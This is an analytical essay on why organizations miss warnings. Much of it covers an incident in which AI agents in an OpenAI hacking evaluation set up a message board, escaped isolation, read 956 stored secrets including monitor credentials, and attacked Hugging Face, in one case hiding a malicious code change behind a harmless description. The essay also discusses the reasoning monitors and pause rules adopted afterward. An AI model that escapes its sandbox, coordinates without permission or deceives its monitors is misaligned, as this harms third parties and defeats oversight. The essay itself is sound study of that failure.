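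| July 5 | The shared server has failed overnight. Responders find signs of a break-in at administrator level. | A security breach to repair | The leaders of incident response and, on July 6, the maker of the server's software | Enough to take the server offline. OpenAI doesn't name who approved the restart on July 7. |
| July 19–20 | The monitoring tool reports unusual activity. Responders trace it to ExploitGym and find Hugging Face credentials. | Unexpected behavior by the models, then a likely link to the break-in at Hugging Face | Executives and Hugging Face, then the public on July 21 | Enough to block the evaluation completely |

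The first row is mostly blank. The team that noticed the message board in May may have thought it was a curiosity, reported it to someone who did nothing, or meant to come back to it, and each of these would be a different break.

On June 27, the responders investigated the alert and found that agents were using the shared server both as a message board and as a way to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required". *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), published in *The Next Web*, describes this as their decision. The difference matters because advice leaves the decision to somebody else, but if nobody with more authority considered the question, the advice effectively settled it.

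Agents had gained administrator control of the server the evening before. The responders learned this only on July 5, after the agents' heavy use made the server fail.

OpenAI handled the July breach quickly as a security problem. Within two days it had taken the server offline, closed the routes it knew about and put a rebuilt server into service, which also happened to erase the message board. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were not aware of the board or of the significance of the agents' messages. Responders had identified the board eight days earlier, but the finding had not reached these leaders, who worked in the same company and perhaps in the same department.

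The cyber evaluations resumed on July 7. According to METR, at least tens of thousands of agents ran in parallel, many for several days. The earliest run in METR's data began at about 9 p.m. UTC, and OpenAI's log shows agents back on the public internet about three hours later.

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had suffered a security incident. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked whether its own data was affected.

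When the monitoring tool raised another alert on July 19, responders took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs. In that time, agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. The attack on Hugging Face had ended six days earlier, and warnings read at OpenAI had little to do with that. Many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, had stopped simultaneously early on July 12 for reasons METR could not determine, and Hugging Face had locked out the rest.

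### Where the accounts differ

OpenAI's technical report says that, with hindsight, some of the early signs "could have triggered an earlier response". In its blog post, OpenAI instead wrote "should have", and admitted that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident.

They also treat June 27 differently. The technical report describes the alert and the on-call advice in its main text but leaves both out of its seven-page table of key events. The blog post doesn't mention either. Neither document's timeline includes the internal team's observations in May, so someone who read only the timelines would conclude that nobody at OpenAI had noticed anything before the server failed. The omission may be innocent, since both timelines mainly record what the agents did, but it still leaves a warning out of the summaries in documents meant to explain how earlier warnings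 were lost.

The outside investigation cannot settle what staff knew, and the account of who saw what in May and June comes only from OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only July 7 to 13. METR says the review period formally began on June 26, but that virtually all the transcripts it reviewed were from July 7 or later. The scope excluded the events in May, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

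METR obtained one earlier transcript, from an agent that gained administrator control on June 26. In METR's paraphrase, the agent notes that others working on different tasks have made a bulletin board and are trying to help one another. OpenAI's records therefore contained a plain description of the problem the day before the alert, though nothing published indicates that anyone had read it.

Several OpenAI researchers also told METR that the models involved had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. METR doesn't say when the researchers learned this. If they knew in June, more people knew than OpenAI's account suggests, but if they learned it while investigating in July, the two accounts are consistent.

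The three investigators also had more evidence than they could read. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and received about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and roughly 700 had joined the attack. The investigators gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part, but METR found its summaries unreliable. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description, and the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR saw no sign that the model had played it down on purpose, but could not rule out deliberate distortion elsewhere.

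METR took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report. The investigators stood by their conclusions but acknowledged that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in had affected some of their judgments about wording and redaction.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's report contains none of its employees' reasoning. That is the report's most serious gap for understanding why warnings go unread. It traces the agents' actions to the minute but does not explain the advice on June 27.

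### The e-mails to executives

On September 29 the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had e-mailed top executives months before the incident, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to the article's opening, reproduced in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026), the executives replied that the tests had to move ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said no new security measures followed.

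The Straits Times also published the article, under the title *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives did answer the warning, so "ignored" is not quite right. The reason they gave for setting it aside concerned the release schedule, not whether the monitoring was good enough.

OpenAI's later account supports the employees on that question. The company had software that checked the written reasoning of many models in training and of most coding agents its staff used, but it was not running on the evaluations involved in the incident. OpenAI says its current system would have caught the activity and paged the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That claim should be discounted somewhat, because OpenAI used what it had learned from the incident to improve the monitors for its review, which made them more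 likely to detect it. Still, even a worse monitor would have had a better chance of catching the activity than no monitor.

The e-mails are weaker evidence about the attack itself. The published accounts describe them as being about monitoring in general, with no mention of a message board or an escape. They may have been written before anyone had seen either. The Times viewed the messages, but outsiders can't tell how specific the warning was without seeing the dates and full text.

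OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company takes every safety report seriously, has channels for raising concerns and acts immediately when outside researchers report flaws. He also said the company needed to improve its security faster. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times article, includes these replies. Employees told the Times that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made most day-to-day security decisions, and that Altman was not deeply involved.

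Some staff had already raised security concerns before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, according to five people familiar with the matter cited in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). A long record of complaints can mean that managers are neglecting a real problem, but it can also make the next complaint easier to dismiss because the company has survived all the earlier ones, as NASA's shuttles had survived earlier foam strikes.

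### Which signs justified stopping

Hindsight can make an incident this strange look more predictable than it was. OpenAI called it the first known case of its kind, and one of the outside investigators wrote in Planned Obsolescence about how much the attack had surprised her. If someone who studies such risks for a living was surprised, it would be unfair to expect an on-call engineer to have predicted it.

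The engineer did not have to predict it, though. OpenAI had switched off safeguards because the agents were supposed to be isolated, so anyone who learned otherwise had reason to stop.

By this test, the signs on June 27 were enough. The responders knew that agents in a hacking evaluation were communicating with each other and using a shared server to reach other parts of the network. They did not need to know about May or the administrator access. The best defense of their advice is that hacking is expected in a hacking test, so an alert traced to ExploitGym may have seemed unremarkable. OpenAI has not said how many such alerts on-call staff received, though dozens a week would help explain the mistake. But the responders had already found the cause of the alert, which included contact between agents that the test was supposed to prevent.

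Stopping would also have caused a fairly short delay. After the incident, OpenAI paused training of its next model, Astra, for two weeks, according to an interview with Altman quoted by Mowshowitz. Suppose that pausing ExploitGym would have delayed work by one day and that a serious incident delays it by 14. The pause is then worthwhile if it has more than a one-in-14 chance, about 7%, of preventing the incident. This calculation leaves out the harm to Hugging Face, and losing a day of one evaluation is probably less serious than losing a day of training a major model. The on-call staff could not have known how long a delay an incident would cause, because none like it had happened before.

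But a pause in June would probably have helped only if someone had used the time to ask what the agents were doing and why. OpenAI did pause in July, after a more alarming discovery, and the agents were back on the internet soon after the pause ended.

The case for stopping in late May is weaker. The agents in the May incidents that OpenAI describes were training on ordinary tasks, such as filling in a spreadsheet, and the team that saw them may not have known that hacking evaluations used the same server. But what the team saw justified closing the internet access that day and telling everyone who relied on that server. The delay was unusually harmful because, while the message board and the internet access were still available, OpenAI went on training the model that later led the attack. During one of the training runs that produced that model, agents shared information without permission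 in increasingly serious ways.

The July breach also justified stopping, and OpenAI did stop. Its decision to restart after two days was doubtful, and it needed to consider the signs together before making it. Taken alone, each sign had an innocent explanation: a badly configured server in May, expected behavior in a hacking test in June, and a flaw in third-party software in July. Together, they suggested that the models kept finding ways out and sharing them with each other, in which case repairing one server was unlikely to contain them for long. The leaders who handled the July breach apparently had only the July explanation.

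Hugging Face's announcement on July 16 was one of the signs that made sense only in combination with others. Staff who remembered that their company's agents had recently escaped might have wondered whether the agents were involved, but thousands of people could also have attacked Hugging Face.

Some evidence was in files that nobody seems to have checked for warning signs. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and the benchmark's creators estimated that about 30% to 40% of the target programs could not be broken into in the required way. Agents with impossible tasks were the most likely to look for a way to cheat, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. On July 7, only someone who knew how the agents reacted to failure would have recognized a list of unsolved tasks as a safety warning. To others, it would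 have looked like a problem with the quality of the test.

### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

OpenAI's plan now requires responders to pause the activity when its monitors raise one of the most severe alerts, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the responders had shown that the alert was real, but the run continued. Had the rule applied on June 27, the run would have stopped by default. This reverses the burden of proof that Columbia's engineers faced.

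The rule might not have applied, depending on how OpenAI grades severity. The technical report lists unauthorized coordination between agents and attempts to get around boundaries among the behaviors that will require escalation, but in August the company was still working out the severity levels and the response to each. If too many harmless alerts wake staff at night, they will be tempted to grade fewer alerts as severe.

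The plan also extends OpenAI's existing incident response plan with a procedure for misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend. The procedure will apply whether software or an employee notices the behavior, and it is supposed to name the teams that must respond and the people who can pause a run, isolate a system or approve a restart. That would fill in much of the last column of the table above, but it would have helped with the July restart only if those people had also received the earlier reports. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it handled those reports.

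OpenAI now requires software to monitor the reasoning of every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the model uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning (a form of training by reward). OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of any concerning activity. It was also building a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody responds to the alert.

This approach depends on models writing down what they are really doing. The agents in July did so quite openly, and some wrote that the attack was unauthorized. Astra's written reasoning may be less informative. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's own tests had found a substantial decline in how much this reasoning can reveal about potential misbehavior.

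OpenAI had made some visible progress by then. Altman said that the company had moved a lot of computing power to alignment research and the new monitoring systems, and that a larger training run remained on hold. In September the company updated *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, which explains that OpenAI first understood the incident mainly as a security issue and later recognized the models' misaligned strategies as the cause. That correction matters for deciding who should receive such evidence, because a security team will look for the vulnerability in the server, while an alignment team will investigate why the model was looking for one.

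OpenAI also said in September that within weeks it would publish a framework for reporting such incidents. Reporting under it would be voluntary. Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI watchdog called the Midas Project, told Fortune that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not have covered these events.

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three members of its safety team. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the incident. Korbak said the company had told him in person, but not in writing, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. The third,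 Jasmine Wang, said OpenAI had accused her of accessing an executive's e-mail, but that the company had given her that access for recruiting.

Outsiders can't judge who is right without the evidence behind the firings. In a joint letter on October 8, the three wrote that the firings were making current employees "afraid to speak". They also feared that OpenAI might use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

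## What experiments show about information that groups hold and do not use

Before the Hugging Face attack, several people at OpenAI had each seen part of what the agents were doing, much as FBI and CIA staff had each seen part of the September 11 plot. Investigators can show that nobody combined the parts, but they cannot rerun events to find out why. Psychologists can create a similar situation on a small scale, and rerun it, by controlling who in a group knows what.

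### Facts that only one person has

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose a student body president from three invented candidates. Each candidate came with 16 facts. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while the other two each had four good points and four bad ones. When every member read all the facts, 83% of 18 groups chose A.

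For another 38 groups, the researchers divided the facts among the members. Each member read all or most of a rival's good points, but all four of A's bad points and only two of A's eight good ones. Each member had a different two, so the group together still had A's complete record. The instructions warned everyone that other members might know things they did not. Only 18% of these groups chose A.

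Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile, because members can identify the best option only by combining their facts. Discussion tended to strengthen the bias rather than correct it. In the groups whose facts favored Candidate B, 61% of members preferred B before the discussion and 75% preferred B afterward.

Part of the explanation is arithmetic, since a fact that four people know has four chances of coming up. If each person has a 30% chance of mentioning a fact they know, a fact known to all four has a 76% chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact known to only one. People also argue for the option they already prefer, and in these groups the facts that everyone knew supported the wrong option.

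Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch combined 72 studies of almost 4,800 groups in *Information Sharing and Team Performance*. In hidden-profile tasks, groups spent far more time on shared facts than on unshared ones, a difference of 1.38 standard deviations. Groups that brought out more unshared facts performed better, with a correlation of .50. Lu, Yuan and McLeod later analyzed 65 studies and found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the profile was hidden than when everyone had all the facts, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*.

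Discussing facts that everyone already knows may not itself do much harm, provided the unshared facts also come up. Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021), in *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’*, report two further figures from Lu's analysis: decision quality correlated .56 with how much of the unshared information a group covered, but only .25 with how far the discussion concentrated on it. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, similarly found that only the amount of unshared information discussed affected the quality of decisions.

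The 18% figure is weak evidence of how often real committees choose badly, because the experimenters arranged the facts so that the unshared ones would overturn the obvious answer. In ordinary work, the facts only one person knows often support the same choice as the facts everyone knows, so a group can overlook them without choosing wrongly.

The preference for common facts seems to extend beyond students. Abele, Stasser and Vaughan-Parsons, in *Information Sharing and Cognitive Centrality*, gave senior business executives a hiring task and let them look up their own information. The executives also mentioned common facts more than unique ones, though apparently for different reasons than laboratory groups. The link between information sharing and performance is less certain. When Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch looked only at objective measures such as profits or simulation scores, the correlation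 for sharing of any kind fell to .21, based on eight studies. These experiments also leave out a problem in large organizations, where the person with the missing fact may not be in the room.

### Getting the facts mentioned, and believed

Nicholson and colleagues cite a calculation that almost half of groups would fail a hidden-profile task even if members exchanged every fact, because people discount information that contradicts their first preference. Knowing what other members prefer makes this worse. In one experiment they describe, 61% of people who didn't know the others' preferences solved the problem, compared with 28% of those who did know. Among groups meeting face to face, 40% succeeded if they exchanged facts before preferences and 7% if they exchanged preferences first.

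That is a large gain for a change in the agenda, although 60% of the groups still failed. Other remedies have had mixed results. Ranking all the options, having a member who really disagrees, and telling members who knows what have each improved both the exchange of facts and the decision. So has an exercise that Nicholson and colleagues tested, in which groups imagined that their decision had gone badly wrong and explained why. Giving each member a candidate to defend brought out more unshared facts but did not improve the decision, and making groups answerable to an outside audience improved neither.

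Software can do some of this work. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) ran a hidden-profile hiring task with 138 groups of three, who talked by online chat. In two-thirds of the groups, a language model summarized the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for alternatives when agreement came too quickly. It did not have the correct answer. Groups with the model chose correctly 56.5% of the time, compared with 32.6% for groups without it.

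It is less clear that the model helped by bringing out hidden facts. Members of each group held six private facts about the best candidate. Groups without the model mentioned 1.7 of them on average, and groups in which it addressed everyone together mentioned 2.3. Groups in which it messaged members privately mentioned 1.9, an increase that could be due to chance, yet they chose correctly just as often as the groups it addressed together. A decision counted as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate, and groups with a model were much more likely to vote unanimously. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from helping people agree.

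### Passing on bad news

Members of a hidden-profile group usually have no reason to withhold a fact, but someone with bad news often does. In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser reported an experiment in which participants learned of a telephone message containing good or bad news for another participant. The experimenters left, and an actor playing the other participant came in.

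Of the 36 people tested, 35 told the recipient there was a message for him. Among those with good news, 82% also told him it was good, but only 26% of those with bad news told him it was bad, even after he asked whether they knew anything else about the call. An organization that records only whether a report was sent would count all 35 as successes, including those who didn't say the news was bad.

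Rosen and Tesser called this the MUM effect, for "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". Dibble (2008), in *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News*, found it again when 165 participants had to give a friend or a stranger the result of a fake test. Participants waited longer before revealing a low score, and friendship made no clear difference. Some questioned whether the test was valid, but only when the score was low. In another of Dibble's experiments, delay and reluctance rose steadily as scores went from high to middle to low, so eagerness to share good news probably accounts for part of the effect.

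*Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979) describes a field experiment in which researchers left postcards on public transport in five European cities. Except in Madrid, people returned fewer of the cards that carried bad news, but only when the message was important. Dibble also mentions a study of an agency for disabled people, where staff took longer to tell applicants about refusals of aid than about approvals.

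Researchers disagree about why people are reluctant to deliver bad news. Several experiments that Dibble reviews suggest that messengers fear looking bad. *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, an experiment with 309 people, found that reluctance was much the same whether the recipient got in touch in person, by text or by e-mail. This fitted a private fear of upsetting the recipient better than a fear of looking bad. The reason matters in practice because an anonymous reporting system protects the messenger's reputation but doesn't help someone who dreads hurting a colleague.

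None of these messengers was telling a boss that the boss's project was in trouble. The evidence on that situation comes mostly from interviews. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees, 85% of whom said that at least once they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a superior. The most common reason was fear of being seen in a bad light. The figure includes anyone who had felt this even once, so it doesn't show what share of concerns went unspoken. Unlike Rosen and Tesser's participants, engineers and auditors have a professional duty to report problems. But they also depend on the recipient for their pay, so it would be optimistic to assume that they usually fulfill that duty.

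### Choosing not to know

Some readers would rather not receive a warning. In *Information Avoidance*, a 2017 review, the economists Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein say that people actively avoid information if they know it is available and would decline it even if it were free. One of their examples is investors, who check their portfolios less often after the market falls.

The best-known experiment on willful ignorance is by Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007). Participants chose either $6 for themselves and $1 for a stranger, or $5 for each. When they could see both people's payments, 74% chose the equal split. In another version, participants saw only their own payments. The $6 option might give the stranger $1 or $5, and they could find out which by clicking a button at no cost, but 44% of them didn't click.

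Vu and colleagues combined many experiments of this type in 2023 and found that about 40% of people avoided the information. Generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when everyone received it. Some people avoid it because they don't bother to click, not because they want an excuse. Exley and Kessler tested more than 4,000 people and concluded that the wish to protect one's image explains substantially less of the avoidance than researchers had thought.

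That ambiguity is greater at work, where finding out usually costs money. A manager who declines to pay for another test may be protecting a deadline or spending a limited budget sensibly, and an outsider cannot tell which. The experiments make it more credible that the manager is protecting the deadline when knowing the result would oblige them to do something expensive, as it would have for the banks that bought mortgages in 2006, but they cannot show which explanation is right in a particular case.

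### Drug alerts

People also miss warnings because they get too many, even when they aren't trying to avoid them. Hospitals have measured this better than most organizations because their prescribing software records how doctors respond to warnings about allergies and dangerous drug combinations. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts.

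Nanji and colleagues (2014) examined alerts given to doctors treating outpatients and judged about half of the doctors' overrides appropriate. A doctor may override a drug interaction alert, for instance, because the patient has taken both drugs together for years. A high override rate can therefore mean that doctors are careless or that the alerts are poor, and hospitals have to review individual cases to tell which.

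The number of warnings people receive and the way they are displayed also affect whether people act on them. Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that each additional reminder during a patient's visit made a clinician about 30% less likely to accept one. Paterno and colleagues (2009) compared two hospitals that used the same list of drug interactions, only one of which sorted its alerts by severity. Clinicians there accepted 29% of moderately severe alerts, compared with 10% at the hospital that displayed all alerts in the same way. They could override these alerts at both hospitals. Clinicians also accepted all of the most severe alerts where the software sorted them, compared with 34% where it did not, but this is weaker evidence because the sorting software would not let them go ahead with those prescriptions.

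A doctor sees a drug alert while deciding what to prescribe, has the patient's history at hand, and can usually judge the alert in seconds. Someone reading flagged reports in a large company has less context and needs more time for each one. The hospital percentages should not be applied to company reports, though the effect of volume probably carries over.

### A thousand flags

Suppose a company has 100,000 transcripts, 20 of which contain a real warning. A filter catches 90% of those 20 and wrongly flags 1% of the transcripts that contain no warning. It produces 18 real flags and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 2% of the flags are real. At five minutes each, reading all the flagged transcripts takes about 85 hours. The table changes these numbers one at a time.

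| Change | Real flags | False flags | Share that are real | Hours of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 1,000 | 1.8% | 85 |
| Filter catches every real warning | 20 | 1,000 | 2.0% | 85 |
| Filter catches half of them | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% | 84 |
| It wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest | 18 | 100 | 15% | 10 |
| It wrongly flags 5% of the rest | 18 | 5,000 | 0.4% | 418 |
| 200 transcripts contain a real warning | 180 | 1,000 | 15% | 98 |
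| Only 2 do | about 2 | 1,000 | 0.2% | 83 |
| Each flag takes 30 minutes to read | 18 | 1,000 | 1.8% | 509 |

The reader's workload depends almost entirely on the number of false flags and how long each takes to check. A filter that misses half the real warnings creates nearly as much work as one that catches them all, so a busy reader can't notice the difference. Cutting false flags to a tenth of their number saves 75 hours, but most filters can do this only by becoming stricter, which makes them miss more real warnings.

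### When a flag is worth reading

A reader who finds that 98 flags in 100 are false may reasonably feel that the work is pointless. Whether it is depends on what the other two are worth. A flag is worth examining when the chance that it is real, multiplied by the loss that examining it would avoid, exceeds the cost of looking:

*chance it is real × loss avoided > cost of looking*

If a reader's time costs $120 an hour, spending five minutes on a flag costs $10. With a 1.8% chance that the flag is real, reading it is worthwhile if catching a real warning avoids a loss of more than about $565. Most warnings of serious harm involve losses well above that. Even with a 0.2% chance, the threshold would be only $5,000.

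The loss avoided, however, is only the harm multiplied by the chance that reading the flag leads somebody to prevent it. If managers act on only one real warning in ten, the $565 threshold rises to $5,650. An organization that ignores what its readers find therefore makes reading less worthwhile, and may then cite the poor results as a reason to read less.

The rule also depends on the reader having time for every flag that passes. In 20 hours, she can read 240 of the 1,018, and if she picks them at random she will find about four of the 18 real warnings. She would do better to start with flags that are likely to be real, involve a large avoidable loss, and are quick to check. Sorting alerts by severity does part of this.

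The same rule explains why nobody reads the transcripts that the filter did not flag. There are almost 99,000 of these, and two contain real warnings. At $10 per transcript, reading them all is worthwhile only if each warning found avoids a loss of about $500,000. Some warnings would be worth that much, but a spot check would probably miss both. Reading 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged transcripts would take 83 hours and have about a 2% chance of finding either one. To learn how much its filter misses, the company would have to hide known examples among the transcripts and count how many the filter flags.

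## What the cases share and where they differ

The eight cases failed at different points, so a fix for one might have been useless in another. A better filter might have found the close calls at Reagan National Airport, but it could not have helped Richard Bowen, whose warning was already in the inboxes of Citigroup's top executives.

| Case | What was on file | Who had read it | Main break | Who lacked it | Time from warning to harm |
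|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 11 | A memo on flight schools, a report on Moussaoui, cables on two hijackers | A few FBI analysts and agents; 50 to 60 readers of the cables | Not passed on | The FBI's acting director; watchlist staff | 3 weeks to 20 months |
| Columbia | Film of the foam strike, engineers' doubts about their own analysis | Hundreds had the film; the engineers knew the doubts | Altered in summary | The Mission Management Team | 15 days |
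| Boeing 737 MAX | A test pilot's 10-second reaction | Boeing engineers | Not passed on | The FAA; Boeing's chief project engineer | Almost 6 years |
| Mortgage reviews | Clayton's failing grades, Bowen's defect rates | Banks buying the loans; Citigroup managers | Received and set aside | Investors | Over a year |
| Washington collision | Radar tracks, controllers' proposals | Nobody had counted the encounters; controllers knew the danger | Nobody looked | FAA managers who could move the route | 3 to 11 years |
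| GPT-4o update | Testers' sense that the model was slightly off | Those who approved the launch | Received and set aside | Nobody | Not published, probably short |
| Tumbler Ridge | Conversations about gun violence | About a dozen employees | Received and set aside | Canadian police | 8 months |
| Hugging Face | A message board, forbidden internet access, a network alert | An internal team; on-call staff | Not passed on, as far as OpenAI's account shows | Leaders of incident response | 2 to 7 weeks |

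The "main break" column is a simplification, because most of the cases contain more than one break. The FBI also softened the Moussaoui evidence when summarizing it, and the FAA received the controllers' proposals but did not act on the danger.

More time to respond did not prevent failure. Boeing had almost six years and the FAA had longer, and both failed, as NASA did in 15 days. Because all eight cases are failures, they can't show that time never helps, but a warning can evidently go unanswered for years if nobody is required to answer it.

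The differences between the cases matter more than the similarities when choosing a remedy. At Reagan National, nobody queried the data, so a search tool would have helped. It would also have helped with the CIA's cables, which one part-time reader pieced together in a month. NASA's managers had plenty of data about the foam, but they needed to hear the engineers' doubts in full, probably from the engineers themselves. At Citigroup and in the GPT-4o launch, decision-makers received the warning but put something else ahead of it. Searching harder would only have given them more warnings.

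Although the warnings failed at different points, the people who received them often judged them by a rule meant for a different question. FBI headquarters wanted a "recognized" foreign power. Shuttle managers wanted a "mandatory need", and the FAA's reviewers asked whether anyone had broken a spacing rule. Citigroup's managers called missing documents "technical exceptions", and OpenAI's reviewers looked for "credible and imminent" planning. Each rule had a sensible purpose, but it let readers dismiss a warning without deciding whether it was true.

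### Five hand-overs

Suppose a warning has to pass through five independent hand-overs, each of which succeeds 80% of the time. The warning then arrives 33% of the time (0.8 to the fifth power). Adding a second, entirely separate and equally reliable route raises this to 55%, because both routes fail only 45% of the time (0.67 squared).

| Arrangement | Warnings that arrive |
|---|---|
| One route, five hand-overs at 80% | 33% |
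| Two independent routes of this kind | 55% |
| Six independent routes | 91% |
| One route, each hand-over improved to 90% | 59% |
| One route with only two hand-overs at 80% | 64% |

Giving engineers a short route to the decision maker, through only one intermediary, does more to get a warning heard than giving them a choice of two long routes.

Even the 55% is optimistic, because real routes are rarely independent. They may start from the same account, as when three FBI lawyers heard about Moussaoui from the same supervisor. They may also depend on the same people to act. The requests for pictures of Columbia's wing began in different offices, but when managers cancelled one, that ended the others too. A second route can even weaken the first if each reader can leave the matter to another, as with the CIA's cables.

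Separate checks can also miss the same problem. OpenAI concluded that its fixed tests before the GPT-4o launch were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy, and that its user trials lacked the right signals to detect it. Good results from both therefore gave the company little more information than a good result from one would have.

A blind spot that everyone shares limits how much extra routes can help. Suppose half of all warnings contradict something the whole organization takes for granted, and these fail on every route. If one route delivers 33% of all warnings, it must deliver about 66% of the other half. A second route then raises the total only to 44%, and even a hundred routes could not raise it above 50%.

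### How disasters build up unnoticed

The sociologist Barry Turner studied British accident inquiries to try to explain where shared blind spots come from. In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, Turner (1976) compared the inquiries into three disasters: a colliery waste tip that slid onto a school at Aberfan in Wales, a collision between a train and a road transporter at a level crossing, and a fire at a leisure center on the Isle of Man.

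In his account, a disaster begins when nothing seems wrong. People hold beliefs about what is dangerous and take precautions that fit those beliefs. During the incubation period that follows, events that contradict the beliefs accumulate without anyone noticing or understanding them. Eventually an incident makes the contradiction impossible to miss. The harm follows, then the rescue, and finally an inquiry that changes what people believe.

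A disaster in this sense is partly a collapse of belief. *A incubação dos desastres*, a set of Portuguese-language slides on a 1997 book by Turner and Nick Pidgeon, gives their definition, in which precautions that people had accepted as adequate turn out not to be. The slides add that knowledge of risks is unevenly spread, so a disaster surprises some people more than others. The collision over the Potomac must have surprised the tower controllers less than the officials who had never counted the close calls.

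Turner found that the three disasters shared several features. One was rigid institutional beliefs, which fits the misapplied rules above. Another was decoys, his term for problems that draw attention away from a more serious one. Columbia's engineers spent most of their effort on the tiles, but the foam had hit a panel on the wing's front edge. In early July 2026, OpenAI's staff repaired a flaw in a server, but the models still tended to look for such flaws.

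He also found that organizations neglected complaints from outsiders. That matters less here because employees and contractors wrote most of the warnings. Their share may only reflect how the cases were chosen, since in each one the organization already had the evidence.

Turner's theory works well for foam strikes, mortgages and helicopter routes, where years without a disaster made a bad assumption look sound. It adds little to the GPT-4o case, in which users exposed the fault within days. It is also much easier to apply after a disaster than before one. Even then, an investigator can date the start of the Columbia disaster's incubation to the first foam damage in 1981 or to NASA's earlier choice of such soft tiles, and the theory gives no way to decide which is right. Organizations that never have a disaster also accumulate small contradictions, so a manager who finds some cannot tell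 from Turner's stages whether a disaster is coming.

### Betts's case against reform

In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the American political scientist Richard Betts argued that better organization cannot prevent intelligence failures, mainly because the evidence before an attack is ambiguous, reforms decay, and leaders often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. If dismissal is the usual problem, a better reporting channel only delivers the warning to someone who will set it aside.

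Betts also thought that most proposed fixes either demand more time than leaders have or create new problems. His footnotes describe two opposite mistakes. In the 1974 Cyprus crisis, American decision makers relied too much on the latest raw reports and too little on finished analysis. Before the Yom Kippur War of October 1973, officials disregarded raw warning signs because finished analysis had played down the chance of war. A rule that corrected one mistake would have encouraged the other. Similarly, sending engineers' unedited doubts to shuttle managers would have helped with Columbia but could overwhelm the managers on an ordinary flight.

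His evidence also casts doubt on reorganization as a remedy. After the 1973 war, proposals for Israel included a special intelligence adviser to the prime minister, a stronger research department in the foreign ministry and a central evaluation unit. The United States already had equivalents of all three, yet its agencies had also failed to foresee the war.

Extra routes have a drawback of this kind. If false warnings are as likely to get through as true ones, adding the second route in the example above gives the decision maker two-thirds more of both to read. Betts mentions that in a brief, junior job on the National Security Council staff, he never had time to read all the analyses relevant to his work.

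He later applied the argument to the reforms that followed September 11. According to the CIA's review of his book *Enemies of Intelligence*, he objects to centers that combine analysis from several agencies because they reduce competition between analysts, create new barriers to sharing and become large bureaucracies that are hard to remove. One such center failed to piece together the Christmas Day plot of 2009, which supports some of his objections.

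Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, reduces the problem to two propositions from Betts: accurate signals are always in the system before a major failure, and failures are inevitable. Even if both are true, repairs can still reduce the number of failures. Hospitals will always miss some test results, but missing 1% is far better than missing 20%.

Betts also supports continued reform. According to FAS's *In Print*, he wrote that "the best of intelligence systems will have big failures" and concluded that reformers should prefer incremental changes to radical ones. The eight cases mostly support his conclusion. Removing a stretch of Route 4 from the charts ended one specific danger, while the broader promises to improve safety culture at Boeing and NASA have been much harder to keep.

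His claim about leaders fits the eight cases less well. In five of them, including Columbia and the 737 MAX, the people with authority never received the warning, or received it without the part that mattered. Better routes for warnings could have helped in those cases. Betts was also writing about surprise attacks, in which an enemy works to mislead the analyst. Hijackers change their behavior to escape notice, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face sometimes disguised what they were doing, so his pessimism applies more to those two cases than to those involving foam, faulty sensors or unpaid mortgages.

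### The warnings that came to nothing

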